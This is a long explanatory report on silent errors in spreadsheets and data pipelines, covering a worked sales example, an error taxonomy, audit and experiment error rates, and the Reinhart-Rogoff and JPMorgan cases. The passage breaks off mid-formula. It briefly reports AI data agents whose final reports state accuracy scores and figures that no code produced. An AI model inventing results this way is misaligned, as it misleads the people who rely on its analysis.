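# Spreadsheet and data-pipeline errors, and what they teach about AI-written analysis code

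## What kinds of data error are there, and how does AI-written analysis code work?

Businesses, governments and laboratories use spreadsheets and data pipelines to turn raw records into figures. A data pipeline is a series of steps that loads, cleans, joins and summarises data before a person sees a result. Both can produce wrong numbers, and researchers have studied how this happens in spreadsheets since the 1990s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write much of the code that does the same work. AI-written analysis code means the formulas, queries or scripts a language model writes to answer a question about data.

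Some errors, such as a missing file or a typo in a column name, stop the program, and somebody has to fix them. A silent error is a wrong result from a computation that finished normally and gave no warning, so it goes into the report looking like a correct one.

### One table, from file to report

Suppose a firm keeps its orders in a file that labels each region NA (North America), EU (Europe) or AP (Asia-Pacific). A manager asks which region had the highest sales per paying customer in March.

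| order | date | region | customer | product | amount ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | NA | C1 | 0071 | 900 |
| 2 | 10 March | NA | C2 | 0085 | 700 |
| 3 | 12 March | EU | C3 | 0071 | 400 |
| 4 | 19 March | EU | C3 | 0085 | 200 |
| 5 | 23 March | EU | C4 | 0071 | 300 |
| 6 | 25 March | AP | C5 | 0085 | 9999 |
| 7 | 30 March | AP | C6 | 0071 | 500 |
| 8 | 2 April | EU | C3 | 0071 | 700 |

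A second file gives each customer's account type. C4 has a trial account and the other five customers have paid accounts. A clerk typed C6 as c6 in that file. The customer cancelled order 6 before anyone priced it, so the order system stored 9999 in place of a price. This is a sentinel value, a placeholder that means "missing" but looks like real data.

The right answer is North America, with $1,600 from two paying customers, or $800 per customer. Europe has $600 from one customer and Asia-Pacific has $500 from one. An analysis can reach a wrong answer in many ways.

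The code first loads the data, often with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The pandas file reader treats "NA" as missing data unless the programmer turns that off, so orders 1 and 2 lose their region. When a later step groups the orders by region, pandas leaves out rows that have none, again by default, and Europe has the highest total, $600. The file reader also guesses what type of data each column holds, so product 0071 becomes the number 71. All of this is documented behaviour, and none of these steps raises an error.

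Next the code cleans the data. If it leaves the 9999 in place, Asia-Pacific has $10,499 from two customers and comes out far ahead. If it doesn't remove the April order, Europe rises to $1,300 per customer. Cleaning can also remove too much. Code that deletes "duplicates" by looking only at the customer column drops C3's later orders and leaves Europe with $400.

To leave out trial accounts, the code has to join the two files. A join matches the rows of two tables by a shared key, here the customer code. A lookup does the same for a single value. The usual join here, an inner join, keeps only rows whose key appears in both tables. C6 and c6 are different text, so the join drops order 7, the only real sale in Asia-Pacific. If the clerk had entered C1 twice, the join would have produced order 1 twice and raised North America's sales by $900. The join function in pandas can label each row with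 the table it came from, or check that keys are unique, but only if the programmer turns those options on. A join with no key is worse, because it pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that did this when it had to put two top-five rankings side by side, producing a tidy table of 25 rows.

The code then summarises the data. If it divides sales by the number of orders instead of the number of customers, Europe's figure falls from $600 to $300, below Asia-Pacific's. If it adds up sales and never divides, North America still ranks first, but its figure is total sales rather than sales per customer.

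Even the last step, writing the report, can go wrong. Code might sort the three results from largest to smallest but list the region names beside them in alphabetical order, so North America's $800 appears next to Asia-Pacific. Or the text might add that sales rose 12% on February, although the file has no February orders. *DSAEval* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems on data science problems, found final reports that confidently gave accuracy scores and model settings that no code had produced.

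### The eight error classes

These mishaps sort into eight classes.

| Class | What happens | Example from the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or range | The calculation is the intended one, but the formula is faulty or covers the wrong cells | The sum for March ends at order 6 and misses order 7 |
| Wrong selection of data | The code takes the wrong file, column, period or group of records | The April order counts towards March |
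| Dropped records | Records that belong in the result disappear on the way | Order 7 vanishes because C6 does not match c6 |
| Silent type conversion | Software changes a value into another kind of data unasked | Product 0071 becomes the number 71 |
| Default value taken as fact | What a system returns or stores when it has no answer enters the analysis as data | 9999 counts as a sale of $9,999 |
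| Mislabelled or mismatched entity | A value ends up attached to the wrong person, place or thing | North America's $800 appears beside Asia-Pacific |
| Wrong method or definition | The code correctly computes something other than what the question asked, or in the wrong unit | Total sales stand in for sales per customer |
| Invented data | A figure comes from neither the data nor any calculation | Sales are "up 12% on February" |

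Panko (2008) argues in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* that there is no best classification of errors, only ones that serve a purpose. The classification that paper revisits, which many spreadsheet researchers use, sorts errors by what went wrong in a person's work. Mechanical errors are slips such as typing the wrong number or pointing at the wrong cell. Logic errors come from choosing the wrong procedure or writing the wrong formula for it. Omissions are things the author should have included but did not. This scheme suits a psychologist watching someone build a spreadsheet. It is harder to apply to a finished file, where a planning mistake may have left no trace, and harder still to apply to a language model, which doesn't use a mouse. The eight classes sort errors by what happened to the data, so they fit a clerk's formula and a model's script equally well.

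The categories of error overlap. The North American orders went through a silent type conversion on loading and were then missing from the groups, so they were also dropped records. It makes sense to classify such a case by where it began, so this one is a type conversion. An error is a wrong formula if the author intended the right calculation but wrote it incorrectly, and a wrong method if the author intended the wrong calculation.

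The list also leaves out faults that have not yet harmed a result. Panko gives the example of a number typed into a formula where a reference to another cell belongs. The answer is right until someone changes the assumption without updating the typed number.

### Formulas, queries and scripts

A spreadsheet formula, a database query and a script are all programs. Here is the total for North America in each:

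- Spreadsheet: `=SUMIF(C2:C9,"NA",F2:F9)`
- Query, in the database language SQL: `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'NA'`
- Script, in Python: `orders[orders["region"] == "NA"]["amount"].sum()`

Each picks some records and a column, applies an operation, and should return 1,600. The computer carries out the instruction as written. After the default loading step described above, the Python line returns 0, because no row has the region "NA" any more and the sum of no values is zero.

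*Computational Models of Spreadsheet Development* (2008) points out that typing a value into one cell and a formula into another does not feel like writing code, though the user is writing in a formula language. The spreadsheet then shows only the results. To see a formula, a reader has to select its cell, and the formula may depend on cells far away or on another sheet.

The difference that matters most here is that a script lists its steps in order in one text, while a spreadsheet spreads the same logic over many cells. A reviewer can read a script from the top and see where the April order should have gone. *The Future of Spreadsheets in the Big Data Era* (2018) adds that spreadsheets have few equivalents of the functions and modules that programmers use to divide a large program into parts. Even a single formula can be hard to read. Programmers indent the branches of a complicated condition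 to show its structure, but a spreadsheet author must write the whole condition as one line in one cell, as *Metrics-Based Spreadsheet Visualization* (2008) points out.

Bad values like the 9999 are easier to miss in a script, because it shows no data unless its author prints some. A spreadsheet keeps the data on the screen, where someone scrolling past might well notice the 9999.

### How a data agent works

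A chatbot can write a single formula for a person to paste in. A data agent goes further: it is a language model that writes analysis code, runs it, reads the output and continues until it delivers an answer. The feature that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, use to separate agents from one-shot systems is that later steps can depend on what earlier steps returned. They write an agent's work as a sequence

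(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

in which each a is an action such as running a piece of code, each o is what the agent observes afterwards, each D is the state of the data after that action, and R is the final report or other product. The observation is only a partial view of the data. An agent that prints five rows of a million-row table has seen five rows.

For the manager's question, the loop might go like this. The agent lists the files, loads the orders with default settings and prints the first few rows, where the region of orders 1 and 2 appears as "NaN", pandas' marker for a missing value. It writes a script that filters the dates, joins the customer file, removes trial accounts and groups by region. The script stops with an error because it refers to a column as "Amount" when the name in the file is "amount". The agent reads the message, corrects the name and runs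 the script again. Suppose it has also dealt properly with the 9999 and the lower-case c6. The output is now Europe 600, Asia-Pacific 500, and the agent reports that Europe did best.

The preview showed two large orders with no region. A careful agent, like a careful analyst, would try to find out why. Another might decide that rows without a region are dirty and delete them, which leads to the same wrong answer.

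Zhou and colleagues divide this work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair, and the agent can return to any of these stages as needed. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 systems. Some follow a fixed series of steps, while others rewrite their plan when a result is unexpected. Some use one model throughout, while others give separate models the jobs of collecting data, analysing it and writing the report.

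### Why "the code ran" says little

When a script runs to the end, the computer could carry out every instruction in it, which rules out misspelt column names, broken syntax and a fair number of other mistakes. But the computer was never given the manager's question, so it could not check whether the instructions answered it.

Answering even a short question about data can require many decisions. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) give the example of a business analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue from active customers last quarter, excluding trial accounts. A query can add up revenue instead of averaging it, include the trial accounts, group by sales office instead of customer region, use the calendar quarter when the firm means its fiscal quarter, or match customers by name instead of by a stable identifier. Each of these queries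 can run without an error message and return the name of a region.

The code can also be wrong even when the decisions behind it are right. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long analyses, has a category for coding errors made after the agent has understood the task. It includes joins on the wrong key, rankings in the wrong direction and filters with the wrong boundary, such as one that keeps only orders after 1 March when it should also include those from 1 March.

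The loop is much better at correcting crashes than wrong results. A crash produces an error message, often with a line number, that the agent can use to revise the code. Code with a wrong filter still returns a number, and nothing in the output prompts a revision unless the agent or a person has some reason to doubt it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), which had AI systems write programs to retrieve European statistics, concludes that a program's running successfully is not reliable evidence that its statistic is valid. The programs that ran but were wrong had chosen the wrong filter or unit, returned a table of the wrong shape, or returned wrong values.

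A script can reach the right answer by the wrong calculation. The script that didn't divide by the number of customers still named the correct region, North America. Dutta and Moharir call this a correct answer with an invalid trace, where the trace is the record of what the system computed. Anyone who checks only the answer will count it as a success. But if Europe signs up twenty small customers in April, the same script may put Europe first on total sales even though its sales per customer have fallen.

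### Well formed and plausible

If a clean run is weak evidence, an analyst has to check whether the values themselves are well formed and whether they are plausible. A value is well formed if it has the right shape, such as a number where a number belongs, a date that exists, or a code of the right length. It is plausible if it could be true. The 9999 in order 6 is well formed, since it is a positive whole number in a column of positive whole numbers, but it is not very plausible in a firm whose other orders run from $200 to $900.

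Official statisticians make a similar distinction. Morente-Oria (2025), in *Validation levels*, a guide for European statistical offices, separates structural validation from content validation. Structural checks test, for instance, whether a file has the expected number of columns and whether each has the expected format. Content checks test whether the male and female inhabitants of a country add up to its total, or whether women make up roughly half. A file can pass every structural check and still fail a content check. Researchers who reuse hospital records add a category between the two. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (2016) divides data quality into conformance, which is close to being well formed, completeness, and plausibility. Of these, the completeness check would have caught the error in the North American orders, since a count of blank regions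 after loading gives two where the original file has none.

A plausibility check, an automated test of whether a record or result could be true, can miss errors that produce believable results. If the code fails to exclude the trial account, it reports $900 from two European customers, or $450 each, which is wrong but looks sensible and is in the right format. Finding this error takes a reconciliation, which means comparing the result with a total or source obtained independently. If the billing department has $600 for paying European customers in March and the script reports $900, the difference is a reason to investigate.

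## How common are spreadsheet errors?

Silent errors produce output that looks normal, so researchers cannot count them by reading results. In experiments, they instead ask people to build a spreadsheet for a problem with a known answer, then look for mistakes. In field audits, they check the formulas in finished spreadsheets from real organisations. With both methods, researchers usually report a cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that are wrong, which is typically 1% to 5%.

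### Where the figure comes from

Spreadsheet error rates are similar to those found in research on human error in general. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that people make mistakes in about 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of a program. In four large collections of software inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines had a fault. In 14 laboratory experiments, 967 people working alone made errors in 3.9% of spreadsheet cells on average.

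These experiments count each error once, in the cell where it arose. A faulty growth formula copied along a row counts as one error, and so does a faulty formula that makes twenty later cells wrong. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) call this the "original sin" method and say that almost all researchers use it. Not all of the field audits do.

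Some laboratory figures are much higher, up to 21%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, trace these to experiments that recorded every slip as people typed, including slips they corrected at once. Experiments that asked people to develop a whole spreadsheet gave rates from 2% to 17%. In one of them, individuals got 4.6% of cells wrong, while groups of three given the same task got 1.0% wrong. Powell and colleagues also warn against applying laboratory rates to business, because a laboratory spreadsheet is small, one person builds it in a short time, and hardly anyone uses it afterwards.

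### What auditors found in working spreadsheets

Field audits have found very different error rates. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) pools seven audits and reports errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets overall, but in at least 86% of those in the most recent audits. Much of the difference comes from what each auditor chose to record. The table shows several audits from the review by Powell and colleagues at Dartmouth College, followed by the three researchers' own audit from *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009).

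| Auditor | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Cell error rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK tax authority | 273 | 10.7% | not reported | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| KPMG, an accounting firm | 22 | 91% | not reported | "Major" errors |
| Team of three at NYNEX, a telephone company | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Errors from a formal team inspection |
| Researchers at an industrial firm | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Wrong numbers and risky practices |
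| Mercer, a consulting firm | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | "Issues" that auditors raised about first drafts |
| Dartmouth, wide definition | 50 | 94% | 1.8% | Wrong results and poor practices |
| Dartmouth, narrow definition | 50 | 86% | 0.9% | Wrong results only |

Panko had earlier put the average cell error rate of working spreadsheets at 5.2%. That average came from 43 spreadsheets, 30 of which were the Mercer models. Mercer's auditors had listed points to discuss with the developers, who then revised the models six times on average. Powell and colleagues calculate that without the Mercer models, the average falls to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

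One audit covered 270,722 formulas in 50 files from companies, a college, a state agency and software firms' websites. Students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training ran two checking programs on each file, then read the remaining formulas. They recorded faults in 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of the formulas. The most common fault was a number typed into a formula, and most of those formulas still gave the right result. Wrong results appeared in 2,353 cells, or 0.87% of the formulas.

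How auditors count copied formulas makes an even bigger difference. Those 4,855 cells came from 483 separate mistakes, about ten cells each. If each mistake counted once, as in the laboratory, the rate would be 483 in 270,722, or less than 0.2%. That rate would be too low, because the 270,722 formulas include all the copies.

The denominator also changes from audit to audit. The 3% in the table, from *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008), is a share of all non-empty cells, including labels and typed numbers. Only 241 of the 1,832 faults in that audit were wrong numbers, and the rest were practices that could cause errors later. The rates in the three workbooks were 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%, so their average describes none of them well.

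Panko thinks the Dartmouth audit missed many errors. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, while software inspectors who want to catch most faults read only 100 to 200 lines an hour. The Dartmouth spreadsheets averaged about 5,400 formulas, though many were copies, which take little time to check. The auditors also worked without the people who built them, so they could not always tell whether a sensible-looking formula did what the organisation needed. Inspections that took about a person-week per file found error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. Powell and colleagues agree that their own count is almost certainly too low, so the figure of about 1% of formula cells giving wrong results is best read as a minimum for spreadsheets like these.

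### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

Even a low cell error rate makes an error somewhere in the file likely. Suppose each formula has a probability p of being wrong, and that one formula being wrong says nothing about the others. A spreadsheet with n formulas then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% cell error rate, each formula is right with probability 0.98. The chance that 100 formulas are all right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one error.

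| Cell error rate | 25 independent formulas | 100 independent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

Formulas in real spreadsheets are not independent, because copies of one formula tend to be right or wrong together. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) therefore applies the calculation to unique formulas only. It still gets a 78% to 97% chance of at least one error for its example spreadsheets, excluding one that ran mainly on macros. Counting only unique formulas can lower the estimate a lot, though. If the 100 formulas are really ten formulas with ten copies of each, and 2% of the originals are wrong, the chance of at least one error drops from 87% to 18%.

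Errors also cluster in bad spreadsheets. On the wide definition, 46% of the Dartmouth files had error rates below 2%, while one had a rate of 28%. If half of a firm's spreadsheets had no errors and the other half had errors in 4% of their cells, the average would still be 2%, but a randomly chosen spreadsheet with 100 formulas would have only a 49% chance of containing an error. If each formula independently had a 0.87% chance of being wrong, a file with 5,400 formulas would almost never be free of errors, yet the auditors found no wrong results in seven of the 50 files. Some of those seven may have been small, and the auditors may have missed errors in others.

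The formula also doesn't show whether an error matters. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, checked 25 more spreadsheets, this time with the people who had built them. The auditors raised 381 issues and, after discussion, confirmed 117 as errors. Of these, 47 changed no result, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. For another 66, the researchers could calculate the percentage by which correcting the error changed the result. The change was less than 10% for 47 of those errors and more than 100% for four. The largest error in money terms was over $100 million.

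Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, and five of those came from one small consulting company. The developers had volunteered files they understood well, so the sample may have fewer errors than spreadsheets in general. The study also casts more doubt on Mercer's 6.9%, which would shrink to about 2% if Mercer's clients had dismissed as many issues as these developers did. Panko estimates that about 5% of spreadsheets have errors serious enough to make them unusable.

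### How well people find errors

Organisations often rely on a colleague to check a spreadsheet for errors. To measure how well this works, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet and count how many of them reviewers find. Panko reports that in nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in twenty groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups, with the largest gains on the errors that were hardest to find. In another experiment, individuals found about a third of the errors and groups about two-thirds. Review by three people therefore catches more errors than review by one, but even in the first experiment the groups missed about one error in six.

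Some kinds of error are much harder to see than others. Aurigemma and Panko summarise an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, found 37% of 15 planted errors. More than half noticed a sum over the wrong range, but only 15% noticed a number stored as text, and 6% a faulty lookup. Anderson also tried 11 checking programs on the same file. They scored 82% on the number stored as text but caught none of the typing errors in the data.

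Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko also used 44 student-built spreadsheets containing 97 natural errors. Inspectors, who each checked one spreadsheet, found 54 of the 97, or 56%. Most of the errors came from a wrong plan, such as a misunderstanding of the problem, and inspectors found 48% of those. They found 69% of the errors made in carrying out a correct plan. Two checking programs, including the one built into Excel, gave five useful warnings in 970 opportunities.

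Checking software did far better in the Dartmouth audit, where it led the auditors to about 80% of the errors they recorded. Business spreadsheets may contain more of the errors that software can detect, or the auditors may have missed the errors it can't, which would make the software look better than it was. Aurigemma and Panko suggest settling this by using both the programs and a full team inspection on the same working spreadsheets.

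Most of the evidence on confidence comes from people who built spreadsheets, not people who inspected someone else's. In 1987, Brown and Gould had nine experienced users build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and all nine users made at least one error. On average, the users said they were "quite confident" that their work was correct. According to Panko, every study that has tested for this kind of overconfidence has found it. Panko thinks it happens because people remember the errors they fixed and have no way of noticing the ones they left.

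Panko also describes developers who could not see how their spreadsheet could be wrong after they had spent "so much time" testing it. When asked whether that meant 20% to 40% of their working time, they thought the idea was crazy. Aurigemma and Panko report that software companies spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing, which cuts faults from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.2% before release. Spreadsheets in use at firms have nearly the same error rate as those built in laboratory exercises, so most firms probably do very little of this testing.

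### Formulas that go wrong later

Most of these studies look at finished files, but a formula can also be right when someone writes it and go wrong when someone rearranges the table. For example, `=SUM(B2:B7)` leaves out a new row inserted directly below row 7. It also leaves out a new row inserted directly above row 2, because the range shifts down to `B3:B8`. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, asked five graduate students about the second case, and all five got it wrong.

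They then gave 25 people four tasks based on real spreadsheets. The participants wrote formulas and afterwards added, sorted or moved rows, as they might before passing a file to a colleague. Twelve used Google Sheets and thirteen used Kale, a prototype spreadsheet whose formulas can refer only to single cells, whole rows or whole columns. The researchers did not allow AI tools. Each task contained at least one hazard, a situation likely to break a formula. For each hazard, the table shows how many people handed in work with the resulting error, out of those who could have met the hazard.

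| Hazard | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rows at the top and bottom of a table with totals | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 13 |
| Adding a column next to an average of part of a row | 10 of 12 (83%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Adding rows below an average of test scores | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting a table that a formula refers to | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting a table that contains named cells | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 13 |
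| Moving the first or last row of a range | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Copying a formula that needs a fixed reference | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

Some Google Sheets users noticed a problem but fixed only part of it. In the first task, four people corrected one end of a range that was too short at both ends.

Kale eliminated the error in four of the seven situations. A reference to a whole column includes any new row, and Kale gives each row a permanent identity, so a reference can follow its row through a sort. Neither feature helps with an average over part of a row, because a whole-row reference would include the wrong columns too. The permanent identities also caused two new errors. Two people who had to swap the values in two rows moved the rows instead, and their formulas followed the rows to their new places.

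Coblenz and colleagues compare their 30% to 83% with Panko's 3.9%, but Panko's figure is a share of cells, while theirs is a share of people who failed a task designed to make them fail. They say they do not know how often these situations come up in ordinary work. The study was also small, with participants aged 18 to 27. Kale users got more formulas right overall, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study is still good evidence that people often fail to notice when a rearrangement breaks a formula, and that better software can prevent some of these errors without users having to be more careful.

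### Errors that reached the public

Experiments and audits count errors whether or not they caused trouble. The main source on errors that did is a list of "horror stories" kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of researchers and practitioners. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, removed duplicates and doubtful cases from the list and sorted the remaining 121 incidents, from 1995 to 2026, into categories. They had ChatGPT propose a first grouping and then reviewed the cases by hand.

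| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Formula and logic | 35 |
| Data entry | 19 |
| Data handling, such as copying, sorting and transfer | 17 |
| Hidden or embedded data | 12 |
| Governance and overdependence | 10 |
| Capacity, format and conversion | 6 |
| Deliberate manipulation | 6 |
| Design and usability | 5 |
| Disclosure of the wrong file | 3 |
| Broken links | 2 |
| Security attack | 1 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

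The paper's text gives slightly different totals for manipulation and for unclassified cases. These differences do not affect the main finding that formula, entry and handling errors make up 71 of the 121 incidents and occur in every period.

Thorne and Collins also point out that 32 incidents, more than a quarter, fall into categories that don't require a wrong calculation, namely hidden data, disclosure, capacity, governance and security. In a typical hidden-data case, an organisation publishes a correct spreadsheet without noticing that a hidden sheet lists its staff. But these categories also include data errors. The capacity category includes files that cut off rows and software that changed values into another format, which this report classes as dropped records and silent type conversions. One of the governance cases is a city budget with a misstated deficit. The share of incidents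 with no wrong figure anywhere is therefore probably smaller than a quarter.

An incident enters the list only if someone noticed it, traced it to a spreadsheet and reported it publicly. The list therefore favours large losses and public bodies, and leaves out errors that firms corrected quietly or never found. It cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use. Trends are uncertain too. Hidden-data cases rose from two in the years up to 2014 to eight since 2020, but Thorne and Collins added the cases from mid-2024 onwards in a separate, structured search, which may have found more than the earlier collecting did.

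The kinds of error also differ between the list and the audits. Data entry accounts for 16% of the public incidents but only 1% of the mistakes in the Dartmouth audit. An auditor with only the file usually cannot tell that someone typed the wrong amount, but the person who receives the wrong payment can. The most common fault in the audit was numbers typed into formulas, which newspapers have no reason to report as long as the answer stays right.

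## What went wrong in the most damaging spreadsheet errors?

Most errors that auditors find in working spreadsheets do little damage, and nobody outside the organisation hears of them. A few have reached government budgets, a bank's accounts and a country's response to an epidemic. Three such cases are documented well enough to reconstruct the mistake and calculate its effect: a 2010 economics paper on public debt, a risk model that JPMorgan Chase used in 2012, and the handling of coronavirus test results in England in 2020.

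### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

In their 2010 paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, grouping each country's years by public debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). GDP growth averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three groups with debt up to 90% of GDP, and −0.1% in the group above 90%.

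Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce these figures from the data on the two economists' website. In April 2013 they asked for the working spreadsheet, and Reinhart and Rogoff sent it. It contained four things that lowered the figure for high debt:

- The formulas averaged lines 30 to 44 of the sheet, but the data ran to line 49. The five missing lines held Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
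- The calculation had no figures for Australia and Canada in 1946–50 or for New Zealand in 1946–49, although data existed. All three countries had debt above 90% of GDP in those years. The paper did not mention the gap.
- Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with 19.
- Someone copied New Zealand's figure into the summary sheet as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

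Of the eight classes of error, the short range is classed as a wrong formula or range, and the missing years as a wrong selection of data. The weighting would be classed as a wrong method if it was an error, which Reinhart and Rogoff dispute.

Ten countries had debt above 90% of GDP at some point in the period.

| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years | Figure in the 2010 calculation |
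|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | none |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | none |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | none |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | −7.9% |
| UK | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| US | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

If each of the 110 years counts equally, average growth is 2.2%. The 2010 calculation used the seven figures in the last column instead:

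(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = −0.07

"Growth in a Time of Debt" reported average growth for high-debt countries that rounds to −0.1%. The calculation left out four high-debt years for New Zealand, whose economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of them and shrank by 9.9% in the other. Without them, the country's only high-debt year was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That one year had a seventh of the weight in the average.

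The short range affected this figure less than its fame suggests. It removed only Belgium from the average, because Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% and the high-debt years of Australia and Canada were already missing. Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with every combination of the three main problems.

| Problems present | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
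| Short range only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Short range and missing years | 1.7% |
| Short range and equal weight per country | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

Each problem alone lowers the average by 0.3 points, but all three together lower it by 2.2, because the missing years and the weighting make each other worse. If every year counts equally, New Zealand's bad year is one among about a hundred. If every country counts equally but all five of New Zealand's years are included, its average is a normal 2.6%.

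Because of this interaction, each problem's share of the gap depends on the order in which one corrects them. A fair way to divide the gap is to average each correction's effect over all six possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. On these rounded figures, the range error accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.3 points, the missing years for 0.9, the weighting for 1.0 and the copying slip for 0.1. The range error, the famous spreadsheet mistake, therefore explains about a seventh of the gap, though popular accounts often blame it for the whole gap. Correcting the range alone would have turned the 0.1% decline into growth of about 0.3%, but The Conversation's *The Reinhart-Rogoff error*, for instance, gives the result as 2.2% growth.

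Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the range error on the night they received the critique. In their first statement, which appears in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they argued that the corrected figures still support them, since growth of 2.2% at high debt is little more than half the 4.2% at the lowest debt. Nine days later, in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they denied the other charges. They wrote that archival research requires constant judgements about which data to trust. They accepted that their New Zealand data had been part of the problem and said they had since corrected it. They had also left out Spain in the 1960s, whose low debt and fast growth would have strengthened their result. On the weighting, they quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no deep flaw in their method.

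Reinhart and Rogoff mainly argued that they had always relied on the median, the middle value, which a single extreme figure affects less. They said they had publicly claimed only that growth was about one percentage point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP. Their more thorough 2012 paper put average growth at high debt at 2.3%, almost the same as their critics' figure.

But the published median had the same range error and the same missing years. In a correction that Reinhart and Rogoff posted in May 2013, median growth for countries with debt above 90% of GDP rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, against 2.9% for countries with debt of 60% to 90%. The drop in their own preferred measure was therefore 0.4 points, down from 1.3 in the original paper. With all the years restored, weighting by country gives 1.9% and weighting by year gives 2.2%, so the argument over weighting also matters much less than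 it seems. Either way, the sudden collapse at 90% disappears and a modest decline remains. Herndon and colleagues and their opponents agree that some of this decline may reflect recessions raising debt rather than debt slowing growth.

Politicians had been citing the result for three years by the time the spreadsheet came to light. It was the only evidence on the effects of high debt in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which passed the US House of Representatives. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also often cited the research. No one has shown how much this changed what governments did, and there are reasons to think politicians who wanted to cut spending would have found other support. According to an article in The Conversation, Ryan certainly would have.

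The simplest check for the range error is a row count next to the average, which would have returned 15 in a study of 20 economies. Fixing the range would have left the headline figure nearly intact, at 0.3%. The larger problem shows up when the average is recalculated seven times, leaving out one country each time. Without New Zealand, the average rises from −0.1% to 1.2%. Leaving out any other country gives a result between −0.6% and 0.25%, so a reader who saw these results would have asked about New Zealand.

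### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare money, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Bruno Iksil had built up positions so large that other traders called him the "London Whale."

Banks watch such positions with a measure called value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days, for example one trading day in twenty. The estimate rises when market rates have been moving more from day to day, because the same portfolio could then lose more.

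In early 2012 the office switched to a new value-at-risk model that ran partly in spreadsheets. Thorne and Collins recount that the bank's own inquiry found staff had approved the model under pressure, kept it running by copying and pasting data by hand, and had too few resources for the job. An internal task force published the results in January 2013. *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020), a Dear Analyst podcast episode on the task force's report, goes through the appendix that describes the mistake. The mistake affected the hazard rate, which is the likelihood of default implied by market prices, and an estimate of how closely defaults are correlated. The model needed the relative daily change in each.

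The modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new rate and divide by the average of the two. The formula divided by their sum:

- intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)
- in the spreadsheet: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

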